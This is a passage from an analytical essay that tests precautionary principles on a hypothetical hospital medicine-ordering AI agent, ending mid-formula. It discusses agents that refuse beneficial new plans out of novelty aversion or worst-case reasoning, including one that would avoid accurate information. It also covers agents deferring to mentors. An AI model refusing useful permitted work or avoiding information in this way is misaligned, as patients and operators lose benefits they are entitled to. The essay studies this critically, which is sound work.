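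The table shows the chance that the hospital will have enough of whichever drug runs short. The "after" rows assume an announcement that C is safe, which raises the first model's weight to 82 per cent.

| Time and choice | First model | Second model | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: reserve of A | 33% | 100% | 33% | 60% |
| Before: reserve of B | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
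| After: reserve of A | 33% | 100% | 33% | 45% |
| After: reserve of B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Before the announcement, the best worst-case plan is to stock B whatever the government says. After hearing that C is safe, the agent stocks A instead, even though it knew this news might come and had planned to stock B if it did. An agent that used the weighted average would stock B both times.

If the worst-case agent could foresee its reversal, it would prefer not to hear the announcement. Ordering first would give it a reserve of B and a worst case of 67 per cent, while listening first would leave it with a reserve of A and a worst case of 33 per cent. It would therefore turn down free and accurate information, and might even pay to avoid it. An agent that maximises expected value never has a reason to do this, provided the information is free and the agent can respond to it as it likes.

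This is a drawback of worst-case planning, but it doesn't affect every such agent in the same way. An agent that assumes it will stick to its present plan won't foresee the reversal, so it has no reason to avoid the news and will change course when it learns it. A designer could instead make the agent keep to its original plan, but the agent would then make the kind of choice that worst-case planning is supposed to prevent. It would stock B even after learning that the reserve is certain to be useless under one of the models it still takes seriously.

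Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem still holds despite reversals, because it covers each action at the moment the agent takes it, however often the agent has changed its other plans. Reversals matter more for gradual harm, which the theorem mostly doesn't cover. For example, an agent that keeps starting and abandoning plans to build up a reserve could leave the hospital with too little of everything. The problem shrinks as the agent learns. Once a single model has nearly all the weight, the worst case over the models the agent considers is that model's prediction, so the agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

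### Precaution as a rule of belief

Peterson rejected precaution as a rule for decisions but suggested keeping it as a rule about what to believe. As *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains, his version includes a preference for false positives, meaning it is better to wrongly believe that something is dangerous than to wrongly believe that it is safe. His version also requires decision-makers to consider the views of all the experts.

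Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, attack one rule of this kind, under which evidence that an activity causes serious harm counts for more than equally good evidence that it does not. They object that the weight of evidence should depend on how good it is, whichever way it points. Evidence for and against harm might even come from the same research project. Someone who followed the rule would collect many false beliefs over time.

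A simple calculation supports them. When evidence arrives, the usual rule for updating a belief is:

new odds of harm = old odds of harm × strength of the evidence

Suppose the odds that the new ordering plan is dangerous start at 1 to 999. One study doubles the odds and an equally good one halves them, so together they change nothing. Now suppose the hospital counts evidence of harm twice. The first study then multiplies the odds by four and the second still halves them, so each pair doubles the odds. After ten such pairs, the hospital would think the plan about 51 per cent likely to be dangerous, even though the studies cancel out.

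Harris and Holm do allow a rule that requires a certain level of justification before anyone acts on a belief. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, uses this idea to defend precaution as a rule of belief. The philosopher Keith DeRose's example of a man who remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago illustrates the idea. That memory is enough for him to believe the bank will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if being wrong would make a large cheque bounce. He has the same evidence in both cases, and the stakes affect only how much he needs. The hospital could similarly demand more evidence that the new plan is safe for insulin than for paracetamol, while giving each study its normal weight.

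The Golden Handcuffs agent also leans towards believing in harm, because its starting beliefs include rewards as low as −L. But it updates those beliefs in the usual way, without giving extra weight to evidence of harm, so ten balanced pairs of studies would leave its odds unchanged. Its false beliefs can also fade, rather than accumulate, as successful precedents build up.

However, this even-handed updating doesn't help before there is a precedent, because no study can distinguish a harmless red button from one that brings −L forever. The bias comes from the starting beliefs the designers gave the agent, which allow for an unknown disaster that lowers rewards to −L but not for an unknown benefit that raises them to +L.

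Harris and Holm's argument about accumulating errors doesn't apply to this kind of bias, but the designers still know that the belief in −L is false. The false belief may do little harm if the agent only chooses actions, since its choices depend on probability multiplied by value, and an exaggerated loss with a tiny probability can have the same effect as a realistic loss with a larger one. But a pharmacist who asked the agent how dangerous the red button was would get an answer based on a deliberate exaggeration. To give the pharmacist an honest estimate, the hospital would need a second set of beliefs without the −L.

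## Does strong precaution forbid every option, itself included?

A defender of precaution can answer Peterson by rejecting one of his other conditions. Sunstein argues more directly that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm, so a rule that forbids such risks forbids every option. If he is right, a regulator could not follow strong precaution even if it were the only rule they accepted. He writes in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

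His fullest example is arsenic in American drinking water. The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous such small amounts were. In the worst case, the old limit would lead to about 112 deaths a year, so strong precaution forbids keeping it.

The lower limit had risks too. It would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein explains that spending on this scale may kill people, because it makes some of them poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. He cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million and one for every $15 million, so spending $200 million a year might cause between 13 and 28 deaths annually. The expense could also leave people with worse water. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that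 in places where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more, the cost of removing it had forced water companies to close, and their customers had to dig wells with even more contaminated water.

On these figures, the lower limit might prevent more than 100 deaths a year or cause more than 20. Strong precaution therefore forbids it too, and also forbids any compromise between the two limits, since a compromise carries some of both risks. Economists dispute whether expensive regulations cause deaths, and Sunstein doesn't insist that they do. He needs only a plausible suspicion of harm, because that is enough to trigger strong precaution.

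Strong precaution can contradict itself even over a single substance. Ground-level ozone may cause deaths, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts, so strong precaution seems to require both strict limits on it and no limits.

### Delay also does harm

Harris and Holm reach a similar result by considering the harm that delay can cause. They were answering Walter Glannon, who had urged a pause before anyone developed treatments to extend human life. One of his examples was a gene variant that protects against malaria in people with one copy but causes sickle cell disease in people with two. Glannon was wary of removing it because people would also lose the protection. Harris and Holm reply that thousands of people would die of sickle cell disease during the pause, and that anyone who wants to avoid harm should hesitate before allowing that too. They call this the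 "paradox of precaution".

They also describe a regress in which strong precaution stops anyone from collecting the evidence it requires. Before selling a genetically modified crop, a grower would want a large field trial to find out whether the crop's genes spread to other plants. But the trial might spread them, so strong precaution rules it out. It also rules out the smaller trial that could have shown the large one to be safe, and the laboratory work before that.

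The regress is the weaker of the two arguments. Jonathan Hughes points out that a small trial puts much less at risk than commercial planting, so a rule with a reasonable threshold for harm would allow the trial and hold back the planting. A regulator can also choose a milder measure than a ban, such as a buffer zone around the modified crop to prevent cross-pollination.

Hughes also has an answer to the paradox. He thinks the amount of evidence needed to trigger precaution should depend on both the harm the precaution might do and the harm it is meant to prevent. A regulator would then need much better evidence to delay a cure for sickle cell disease than to delay a new food colouring. But he gives up the strongest versions of precaution, which always demand strong evidence of safety. He accepts that they are open to the paradox, because often nobody has such evidence for either choice.

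### Attempts to save the strong version

Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, looked at several attempts to save strong precaution and found none that worked. One appeals to common sense. The philosopher Per Sandin imagines a hiker who decides not to drink from a stream because there might be a dead reindeer further up. The hiker seems to be following a precautionary rule without being paralysed by it. Clarke suggests that the hiker is also unconsciously keeping track of his thirst, and would drink if he were close to collapse. If so, he is weighing one risk against another. Clarke admits that psychologists don't yet know enough to settle the matter.

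John Weckert and Jim Moor propose ranking duties instead. Most moral philosophers think the duty not to cause harm is generally stronger than the duty to do good. If a new product might injure people and a ban would only deprive them of a benefit, this ranking favors the ban. Clarke objects that the ranking doesn't help when both options could cause harm. His example is the United States deciding whether to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gases. American emissions contribute to climate change, but deep cuts might cause hardship and unrest, and the government would bear some responsibility either way. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that regulating is also a government action, so the duty not to cause harm counts against harmful regulations too.

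Ranking its duties would help the hospital's medicine agent even less. The agent places orders under both the old plan and the new one, so if a patient goes without insulin under the old plan, the agent hasn't merely failed to help.

Stephen Gardiner's proposal avoids the paradox because he would have people choose the option with the best worst case, and some option will always do at least as well as the rest by that standard. But he limits this to cases where people know little about the probabilities, face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives, and care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Clarke thinks these conditions exclude many of the disputes in which people appeal to precaution. In the argument over genetically modified food, for instance, both sides care a great deal about whether everyone has enough to eat. Steel adds that the cases that meet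 Gardiner's conditions are so easy that many other rules would give the same answer.

A simpler reply is to ignore negligible risks. This gets rid of fanciful worries, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own risk is also too large to ignore. Suppose the hospital ignores any chance of a fatal shortage below one in a million. If the old and new ordering plans each carry a one-in-1,000 chance, strong precaution still forbids both.

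### Steel's repair

Steel's solution is to require that a precaution be proportionate, which involves two conditions. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. A version specifies how much evidence and how much harm are needed to trigger a response, and what that response is. Efficiency means that people should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

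In the arsenic case, suppose the rule restricts any policy that might cause more than 50 deaths a year. The old limit might cause 112, so the rule recommends changing it. The expense of the lower limit might cause up to 28, leaving aside the contaminated wells, so the rule doesn't count against it. The rule is therefore consistent and recommends the lower limit. If a limit of 20 parts per billion also kept possible deaths below 50 and cost less, efficiency would favour that. But if the rule restricted any policy that might cause more than 20 deaths a year, it would forbid both the old limit and the new one, and Steel would reject that version.

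Steel similarly argues, according to Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. An effective carbon tax, by contrast, would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent of the world's economic output by 2050. A rule against catastrophes would therefore support the tax without forbidding it. Manson objects that nobody has clearly said what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. Someone who thought the tax would be catastrophic could apply the same rule and reach no conclusion.

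Boyer-Kassem, in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019), thinks that Steel escapes the dilemma, but notes that applying the result requires further discussion and value judgments. These are needed because moving the threshold from 50 deaths to 20 in the arsenic example turns a clear recommendation into a contradiction. Sunstein had predicted that repairing the principle would make it more like weighing a measure's health benefits against its health costs. Steel's version moves in that direction, although it still treats 51 possible deaths very differently from 49.

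### How a rule against novelty escapes

A rule against novelty can much more easily avoid forbidding every option, because all the options may carry risks but often only one is new. If the hospital bans new ordering plans, it can still use the old one. The ban even passes Steel's test of consistency, because keeping the old plan isn't new. But a ban on everything new does worse on the broader idea behind proportionality, that a precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is, because it treats a new label and a new blood thinner alike.

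Sunstein's explanation of why strong precaution seems to work gives another reason to distrust this escape. He suggests that people find the principle helpful, even if it forbids every option, because they wear "blinders", noticing some of the risks and overlooking others. One cause is loss aversion: losing something feels worse than failing to gain it. In experiments, people who had been given a coffee mug valued it much more than people who hadn't. People considering a new technology similarly notice what it might take away from them more than what they would miss by banning it.

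Familiarity has a similar effect. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year, but driving worries people less than newer risks such as genetically modified food. Many people also assume that nature is benign, but according to a study that Sunstein cites, human sources caused only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England from ionising radiation. Clarke adds that the usual versions of the principle apply to one proposed action at a time, so people may not think to apply it to the alternative.

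A ban on novelty turns these habits into a rule. Suppose the hospital knows that its old plan leaves 12 patients a year without a drug they need, and good evidence suggests that the new plan would cut that number to four. Under the ban, the harm to those 12 patients has no bearing on the choice, though a rule against risk would at least count it against the old plan.

If the rule treats the harms of the familiar option as strictly as those of the new one, it forbids both, and a novelty-averse agent cannot act. Its designer can let it act by leaving the familiar option's harms out of the rule, but the agent then disregards known harms.

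A fixed penalty for novelty partly avoids this. In the earlier figures, the agent valued the usual plan at 100 a month and a new plan that was certain to work at 90 after a penalty of 40. It would switch if known harms reduced the usual plan's value below 90. So the agent counts those harms, but it will give up as much as 40 a month in value to avoid something new. Whoever set the penalty would have to explain what the patients get in return.

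The best explanation is probably that people know more about the harms of the familiar option. A plan that has failed about 12 patients a year for ten years is unlikely to fail 12,000 next year, but it may be hard to set such a limit for an untried plan. Sunstein agrees that caution makes sense when nobody can assign probabilities, although he thinks people's fear of new risks extends well beyond such cases.

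The Golden Handcuffs agent prefers the familiar for a similar reason. Years of safe orders have ruled out the simplest theories that predict disaster from its usual order. The remaining theories have to specify when the disaster will start, and this added complexity usually gives them less weight. The agent has no such record for the red button, so it can't rule out the simple theories that predict disaster from pressing it.

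This defence avoids the dilemma because it doesn't depend on overlooking anything. But it treats novelty as evidence, and fails when the familiar option is the one with no known limit to its harm. People have burned coal for centuries, and in one of Sunstein's examples, a ban on nuclear power might lead them to burn more of it and add to global warming.

### Applying the rule to itself

If newness by itself counts against an action, it also counts against putting a novelty-averse agent in charge of the hospital's medicines, because the hospital has never done that before.

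The agent doesn't contradict itself, because its rule covers only what it does after the hospital installs it. Similarly, a person can decide for the first time to stop trying new restaurants. Whoever recommends the agent does face a difficulty. If they believe novelty is a hazard wherever it occurs, they have a reason not to install the agent. If they say good evidence about the agent outweighs its newness, they are treating novelty as evidence, and they should explain why the agent won't judge a new ordering plan the same way.

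They could reply that a hospital board can spend months on one decision, while an agent makes thousands a year and may misjudge the evidence. That is a sensible reason to give the agent a stricter rule. But it depends on how reliable the agent is, so a more reliable agent should have a smaller penalty.

A second problem is that the world changes even if the agent doesn't. Suppose the hospital has always ordered 500 vials of insulin a week and has 1,000 in reserve. Then demand starts to rise by 5 vials a week, so that patients need 505 in the first week, 510 in the second, and so on. If the agent keeps ordering 500, the total shortfall after n weeks is:

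5 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 5n(n + 1)/2

This comes to 950 vials after 19 weeks and 1,050 after 20, so the reserve runs out in the twentieth week. The agent has done nothing new, but the hospital has run out of insulin for the first time. To prevent this, the agent would have to place the largest insulin orders on record. It has to choose between a new action and a new state of the world, and a rule against novelty doesn't determine which. An agent that applied the rule only to its actions would keep ordering 500 vials, while one that applied it only to the hospital's stock would order more.

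The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar point about whole societies. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), he describes "blind pessimism" as "avoiding everything not known to be safe" and says that nobody seriously advocates it as a universal policy. *The Beginning of Infinity Optimism* (2017), a blog post on the book, quotes his description of a pessimistic civilisation, where people think it immoral to do anything that others haven't already tried many times.

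Deutsch then argues that precaution itself favours innovation. Past civilisations were so poor and knew so little that their caution about new ideas did them harm. People today may have equally dangerous gaps in their knowledge. A cautious society should therefore innovate, since that policy would always have served people well in the past. A general halt to innovation would also be new, because the traditional societies that changed very little for centuries never had to keep an industrial economy running.

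This is a good argument against halting all innovation, but a much weaker one for any particular invention. A new virus made in a laboratory has no track record, even though innovation in general has a long one. That long record also comes only from societies that survived to keep it. The argument has little force against a single cautious agent, because if one hospital's agent refuses every new plan, people elsewhere can still innovate. It would have much more force if every hospital, laboratory and factory used the same agent.

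### When every option is new

There may also be no familiar option left. Suppose an unprecedented fault shuts down the network that every hospital in the country uses to order medicines, and the pharmacy has three days' supply of insulin left. The agent can resend its usual electronic order and hope the network recovers, phone a foreign supplier the hospital has never used, borrow from a hospital across town for the first time, or wait.

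All four options are new in some way. Nobody has sent the usual order into a dead network before, and waiting could lead to the first empty insulin shelf. If the agent bans anything new, it has no permitted option and is as paralysed as Sunstein's regulator. If it instead subtracts a fixed penalty of 40 for novelty, every option loses 40 and the ranking stays the same. The agent then chooses as if it had no aversion to novelty, even though this is when it has the fewest precedents to guide it.

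A penalty that increases with novelty can still distinguish between the options. In this invented example, each option has a value to patients and a novelty score between 0 and 1, and the agent subtracts either 100 or 300 times the novelty score from the value.

| Option | Value to patients | Novelty score | After a moderate penalty (100 × score) | After a heavy penalty (300 × score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
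| Resend the usual order | 5 | 0.2 | −15 | −55 |
| Telephone a foreign supplier | 80 | 0.7 | 10 | −130 |
| Borrow from another hospital | 70 | 0.5 | 20 | −80 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.3 | −30 | −90 |

With no penalty, the agent calls the foreign supplier. With the moderate penalty, it borrows the insulin, which may well be wiser. With the heavy penalty, it resends the usual order because that looks most like what it has done before, even though the order will almost certainly fail.

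An agent that avoids novelty therefore needs a fallback for cases like this. Cohen and Hutter's agent can defer to its mentor. A designer could also give an agent an emergency plan, but a plan written in advance may not cover an outage that nobody imagined. Or the agent could drop the penalty and choose whichever option is likely to leave the fewest patients without insulin. A pharmacist who took over would probably do the same, because the pharmacist would also have only new options.

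## What an agent loses by never trying anything new

An agent that refuses everything new can keep using a familiar option as long as one is available, and nobody will see what it lost by refusing. The loss can be calculated in an invented example. A hospital's medicine-ordering agent chooses an ordering plan each month for ten months. The usual plan earns 0.6 points a month, or 6 in all. An untried plan has a 40 per cent chance of suiting the hospital. It earns 1 point every month if it does and nothing if it doesn't.

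Over a single month the new plan is worth only 0.4 on average, so an agent that looks one month ahead will never try it. But one month's trial reveals which kind of plan it is, and the agent can then keep the better of the two:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.6) = 4 + 3.24 = 7.24

A failed trial loses 0.6 points once, while a successful one gains 0.4 points in each of the ten months. With only one or two months left, the trial would not be worth it.

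Now suppose the new plan could also cause a disaster, which would bring the ten-month total to −100. Call the probability of this q, and take it out of the 60 per cent chance that the plan merely fails. A trial is then worth:

4 + (0.6 − q) × 5.4 − 100q = 7.24 − 105.4q

This is more than 6 only if q is below about 1.2 per cent. At 0.5 per cent the trial is worth 6.7, so the agent should try the plan. At 2 per cent it is worth 5.1, so the agent should not. The plan is equally new in both cases, so the decision depends on the chance of disaster.

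The size of the disaster also matters. If the hospital held enough reserve stock to keep the loss to 10 points, the trial would be worth running as long as q was no more than about 8 per cent. If the loss were 10,000 points, q could be no more than about one in 8,000.

An agent that is banned from trying anything new, or penalized more than 1.24 points for it, refuses the trial even when q is zero. A smaller penalty lowers the highest q the agent will accept. A designer who has no idea what q is might reasonably use a penalty in place of an estimate, but the penalty should shrink as people learn more about q.

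### Bad luck at the start

In this example one month settles the question, but real results are noisy. Suppose instead that the new plan earns 1 point in a random 70 per cent of months and nothing in the others. It averages 0.7, which is better than the usual plan. A cautious agent tries it and drops it for good as soon as its observed average falls below 0.6.

A failure in the first month, which happens 30 per cent of the time, ends the trial. The agent has about a 62 per cent chance of dropping the better plan within ten months. If it does, it won't discover the mistake, because it will have stopped collecting evidence about that plan. The opposite mistake, keeping a worse plan, is rarer and doesn't last. If the new plan averaged 0.5, the agent would have only about a 10 per cent chance of still using it after ten months, and each further month would make the error easier to see.

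Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will end up biased against risky and new options, even if they didn't dislike them at first. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who use a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it.

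The effect is a problem for anyone who treats novelty as evidence, because the record of other new plans comes partly from learners like these. Suppose a thousand hospitals ran the cautious agent on the plan that averages 0.7, and a researcher collected each agent's final estimate. The estimates would average about 0.47, making the new plan look worse than the old one. The researcher could avoid this error by dividing the total points from all the trials by the total number of months. The result would be close to 0.7, because the hospitals that gave up early would count for less.

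Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. If the agent had to run each new plan for three months before judging it, its chance of having dropped the better plan by then would fall from 51 to 22 per cent. But it would also run every hopeless plan for three months, and Denrell and March warn that this kind of protection makes learners persist with poor options.

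### Safety through trial and error

The losses described so far are missed benefits. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued that refusing to experiment also makes people less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he objected to the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. Later ones are safer because engineers have seen what went wrong, so fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered.

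Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, from resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody foresaw. As Wildavsky and Wildavsky point out in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is, and what would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources such as money, knowledge and organisation. A hospital could try to predict every possible shortage, or it could keep several suppliers and pharmacists who are good at finding substitutes. A better ordering plan might save enough money to pay for those pharmacists. If so, an agent that refused the plan because it was new would leave patients more exposed to the next surprise.

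The argument works for mistakes that people survive, notice and can put right. It works poorly for asbestos, because its victims fall ill long after they breathe it in. By the time anyone notices the error, it has been repeated in thousands of buildings. The people who suffer from a trial also may not be those who gain from it. The first hospital's patients bear the risk of a bad plan, while patients elsewhere benefit from the lesson.

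Wildavsky accepted part of this. In his letter, he wrote that relying on resilience for everything would overload people's ability to respond, and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety*, he also agrees that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. He preferred variety, so that no one mistake could affect everything. For the hospitals, that would mean a few of them trying the new plan on a few medicines each. If all the hospitals used agents that waited for somebody else to go first, nobody would have any results to learn from.

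### Agents that have to try everything

An agent can also explore too much. Researchers call an agent asymptotically optimal if it is certain to end up acting as well as possible, whatever computable world it is in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent has to try everything, again and again.

The pharmacy's red button can illustrate their proof. Suppose the agent has pressed it five times and never presses it again, though it has endless opportunities. One possible world matches the real one exactly, except that the sixth press brings perfect rewards forever. Because the agent never makes that press, it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. It therefore never gets the perfect rewards in the second world, so it isn't optimal there. To be optimal in every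 world it must press a sixth time, and by the same reasoning a seventh. The argument also applies to any other sequence of actions that a program could describe. The proof that the pessimistic agent respects precedent works the same way, but it imagines a disaster instead of perfect rewards.

Some of those sequences may lead into traps. If the agent keeps getting chances to try one that has at least some fixed probability of destroying it, it will eventually be destroyed. So with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would lose many other abilities along with it.

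The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop looking. Even without this assumption, its conclusion would hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had designed. The definition of success is also peculiar, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent stuck in a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference, therefore counts as optimal.

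An example from Cohen and colleagues is a strong argument against demanding certainty, but a weak one against trying new things. Their agent averages over its beliefs and explores only while exploring seems worthwhile. It has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives nothing at first and may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At the beginning, the agent gains on average by testing the second action. If a test at step 100 still yields nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to about one in 103, and another test is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent is right to stop then, even though it might be giving up a large reward.

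One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A sensible agent has to leave many questions like this unanswered, but it can still try an ordering plan for a month.

The team's proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

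### Waiting before a step that cannot be undone

An agent can sometimes learn about a new option by waiting instead of trying it. Suppose, in the original example, that another hospital has already adopted the new plan and will publish its results in a month. Waiting for those results raises the medicine agent's expected total from 7.24 to 7.44. It also removes the risk of disaster, if the results would reveal it. If no results are coming, delaying the trial by a month lowers the total to 7.08.

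Waiting is worth much more when the step is irreversible. Say the new plan requires a contract that the hospital can't cancel, covering whatever remains of the ten months, and that the plan has a probability p of earning 1 point every month. Signing now is worth 10p. Waiting a month for the other hospital's results, and then signing only if they are good, is worth:

0.6 + 9p + 5.4 × (1 − p) = 6 + 3.6p

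So signing at once is better only if p is above about 94 per cent. If there were no results to wait for, 60 per cent would be enough.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of choice for the development of natural land. They called the benefit of keeping a decision open when information is on its way "quasi-option value". Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the value of waiting when the information will come minus the value of waiting when it won't. If p is 70 per cent, the hospital's figures are 8.52 and 6.9, so the quasi-option value is 1.62. A manager who ignored the coming results would compare 7 for signing now with 6.9 for waiting, and would sign too early.

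Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual, so the hospital should sign today when p is 97 per cent.

Fisher and Hanemann stress that the source of the information matters. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. If people can learn only by acting, that strengthens the case for acting at least a little. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing it, and Fisher and Hanemann think that most environmental decisions are more like the forest case. When a trial is needed, a small one may be enough. If running the new plan on paracetamol alone would reveal most of what the hospital needs to know, there is little reason to begin with insulin.

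The prospect of better information doesn't always justify more caution today. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should use less of a useful but possibly toxic substance that builds up over time if scientists will soon know more about it. Better knowledge will let people adjust their use later, which makes them better off on average and less inclined to make sacrifices now. But it also makes their future choices depend more on what scientists find, which adds to the uncertainty about the future, and people often respond to uncertainty by keeping something in reserve.

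If people can fully reverse their earlier use, the case for cutting back now requires that

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

Here v measures how much people value what they consume, and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. The left side is called prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain. The fraction on the right is risk aversion. In a standard family of cases, the condition holds only for people who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. People who would refuse that gamble should use more of the substance while they wait for the science, the opposite of what most defenders of precaution would expect. Some economists' estimates of risk aversion imply that people would accept the gamble, and others imply that they would refuse it.

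Irreversibility adds a reason for restraint. In one simulation with fairly bold people, the prospect of better information cut present use of a substance from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could remove it faster than it decayed naturally. With more timid people, the prospect of better information and irreversibility had opposite effects on present use. In a later survey, Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to keep more options open when there is more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis".

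These calculations depend on what can be undone, what people will learn, and how they feel about risk, and none includes a term for novelty. Gollier and colleagues take their examples from carbon dioxide, asbestos and radon, which people had long been breathing. There is little value in waiting to try a new ordering plan that the hospital can drop next month, but there may be good reason to pause before renewing an old contract for 20 years.

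### What the mentors cannot reach

Leaving exploration to a mentor avoids the worst traps, but it can limit the agent to what the mentor would try. If the pharmacist would never test the new plan, the medicine agent earns 6 points instead of an expected 7.24, even when q is zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the Golden Handcuffs agent does not distinguish between good and bad novel events, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. It has the same kind of reason to avoid the hospital's first month without a shortage as to avoid the first fatal shortage. The agent may also be unable to achieve results that require more skill than any of its mentors has.

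The agent can still do better than its mentors by choosing better among familiar actions. It might avoid a tired pharmacist's arithmetic mistakes, or learn which of several pharmacists to imitate. The ceiling applies to achievements that a short program would detect as new, which include much of what people would want a very capable agent to do.

Other researchers have combined optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers. Ebtekar and Cohen reply that telling the two apart in an unknown world takes further assumptions about that world. They suggest using bolder mentors, if someone can formally verify that they are safe. The agent could then follow the mentor's precedent. But if a safety proof is enough to let a mentor try something new, the agent's designer needs a reason why the agent shouldn't rely on the same proof. One possible reason is that people would check the mentor's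 proof in advance, whereas the agent would be judging its own.

### New ideas and new effects

Much of what people want from a capable agent is new ideas, and an idea can be completely new while changing almost nothing outside the computer that produced it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction.

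According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models found a proof on 18 October that mathematicians had been seeking for 35 years. A day later it was in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A ban on unprecedented events would have ruled the proof out, and no mentor could have set the precedent. Yet a wrong proof would have done very little harm, because Lean would have rejected it.

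A designer can therefore treat thinking of something new differently from doing it. The medicine agent could invent a thousand ordering plans and simulate them all without moving any stock. Restrictions would apply only once a plan was about to affect real orders. In the ten-month example, the agent loses almost nothing by trying ideas it can test this way, and q is close to zero for them.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, and even there checking takes some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, explains that somebody must first check that the statement in the code is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, three or higher, add up to another positive whole number raised to that power. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but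 is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it might well accept a proof of some other statement that wasn't quite what its readers had in mind. The hospital's simulator has the same weakness in a worse form, since its goals and its model of demand may both be wrong.

Xena also describes opening one large AI-written proof only inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete all the user's files. The precaution was against the program, which could act on the computer, rather than the mathematics it expressed.

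Ideas also have effects once people use them. The same OpenAI announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve, which hundreds of papers had relied on. Nothing else changed when the computer finished checking the disproof, but researchers may now look for faster algorithms that they had thought impossible. Some information, such as a recipe for a poison, is dangerous as soon as somebody reads it. To prevent that harm, a designer would have to restrict what the agent tells people as well as what it does, whether the recipe was new or a century old.

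## Asking for help or stopping in unfamiliar situations

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can pause and ask someone instead of refusing. Suppose the medicine agent is about to place its first order for 900 vials of insulin. It could hold the order and ask the pharmacist, who may know that a diabetes clinic is moving into the building. If the pharmacist confirms the order, the hospital gets its insulin after a delay of a few minutes, and the agent has a precedent for the next large order. If nobody is available, the agent could hand the job back unfinished.

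To respond to an unfamiliar situation by asking for help or stopping, an agent has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar, pause without causing harm, and learn from any answer so that it doesn't keep asking the same question.

### How fast the need for help declines

The pessimistic agents decide when to hand over to a mentor by weighing huge numbers of possible worlds. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a simpler test based on how far the present situation is from earlier ones. At each step it either acts or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that.

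Let μ₁ be the chance of getting through the first step without a catastrophe, μ₂ the chance of getting through the second if the first went well, and so on. Over T steps:

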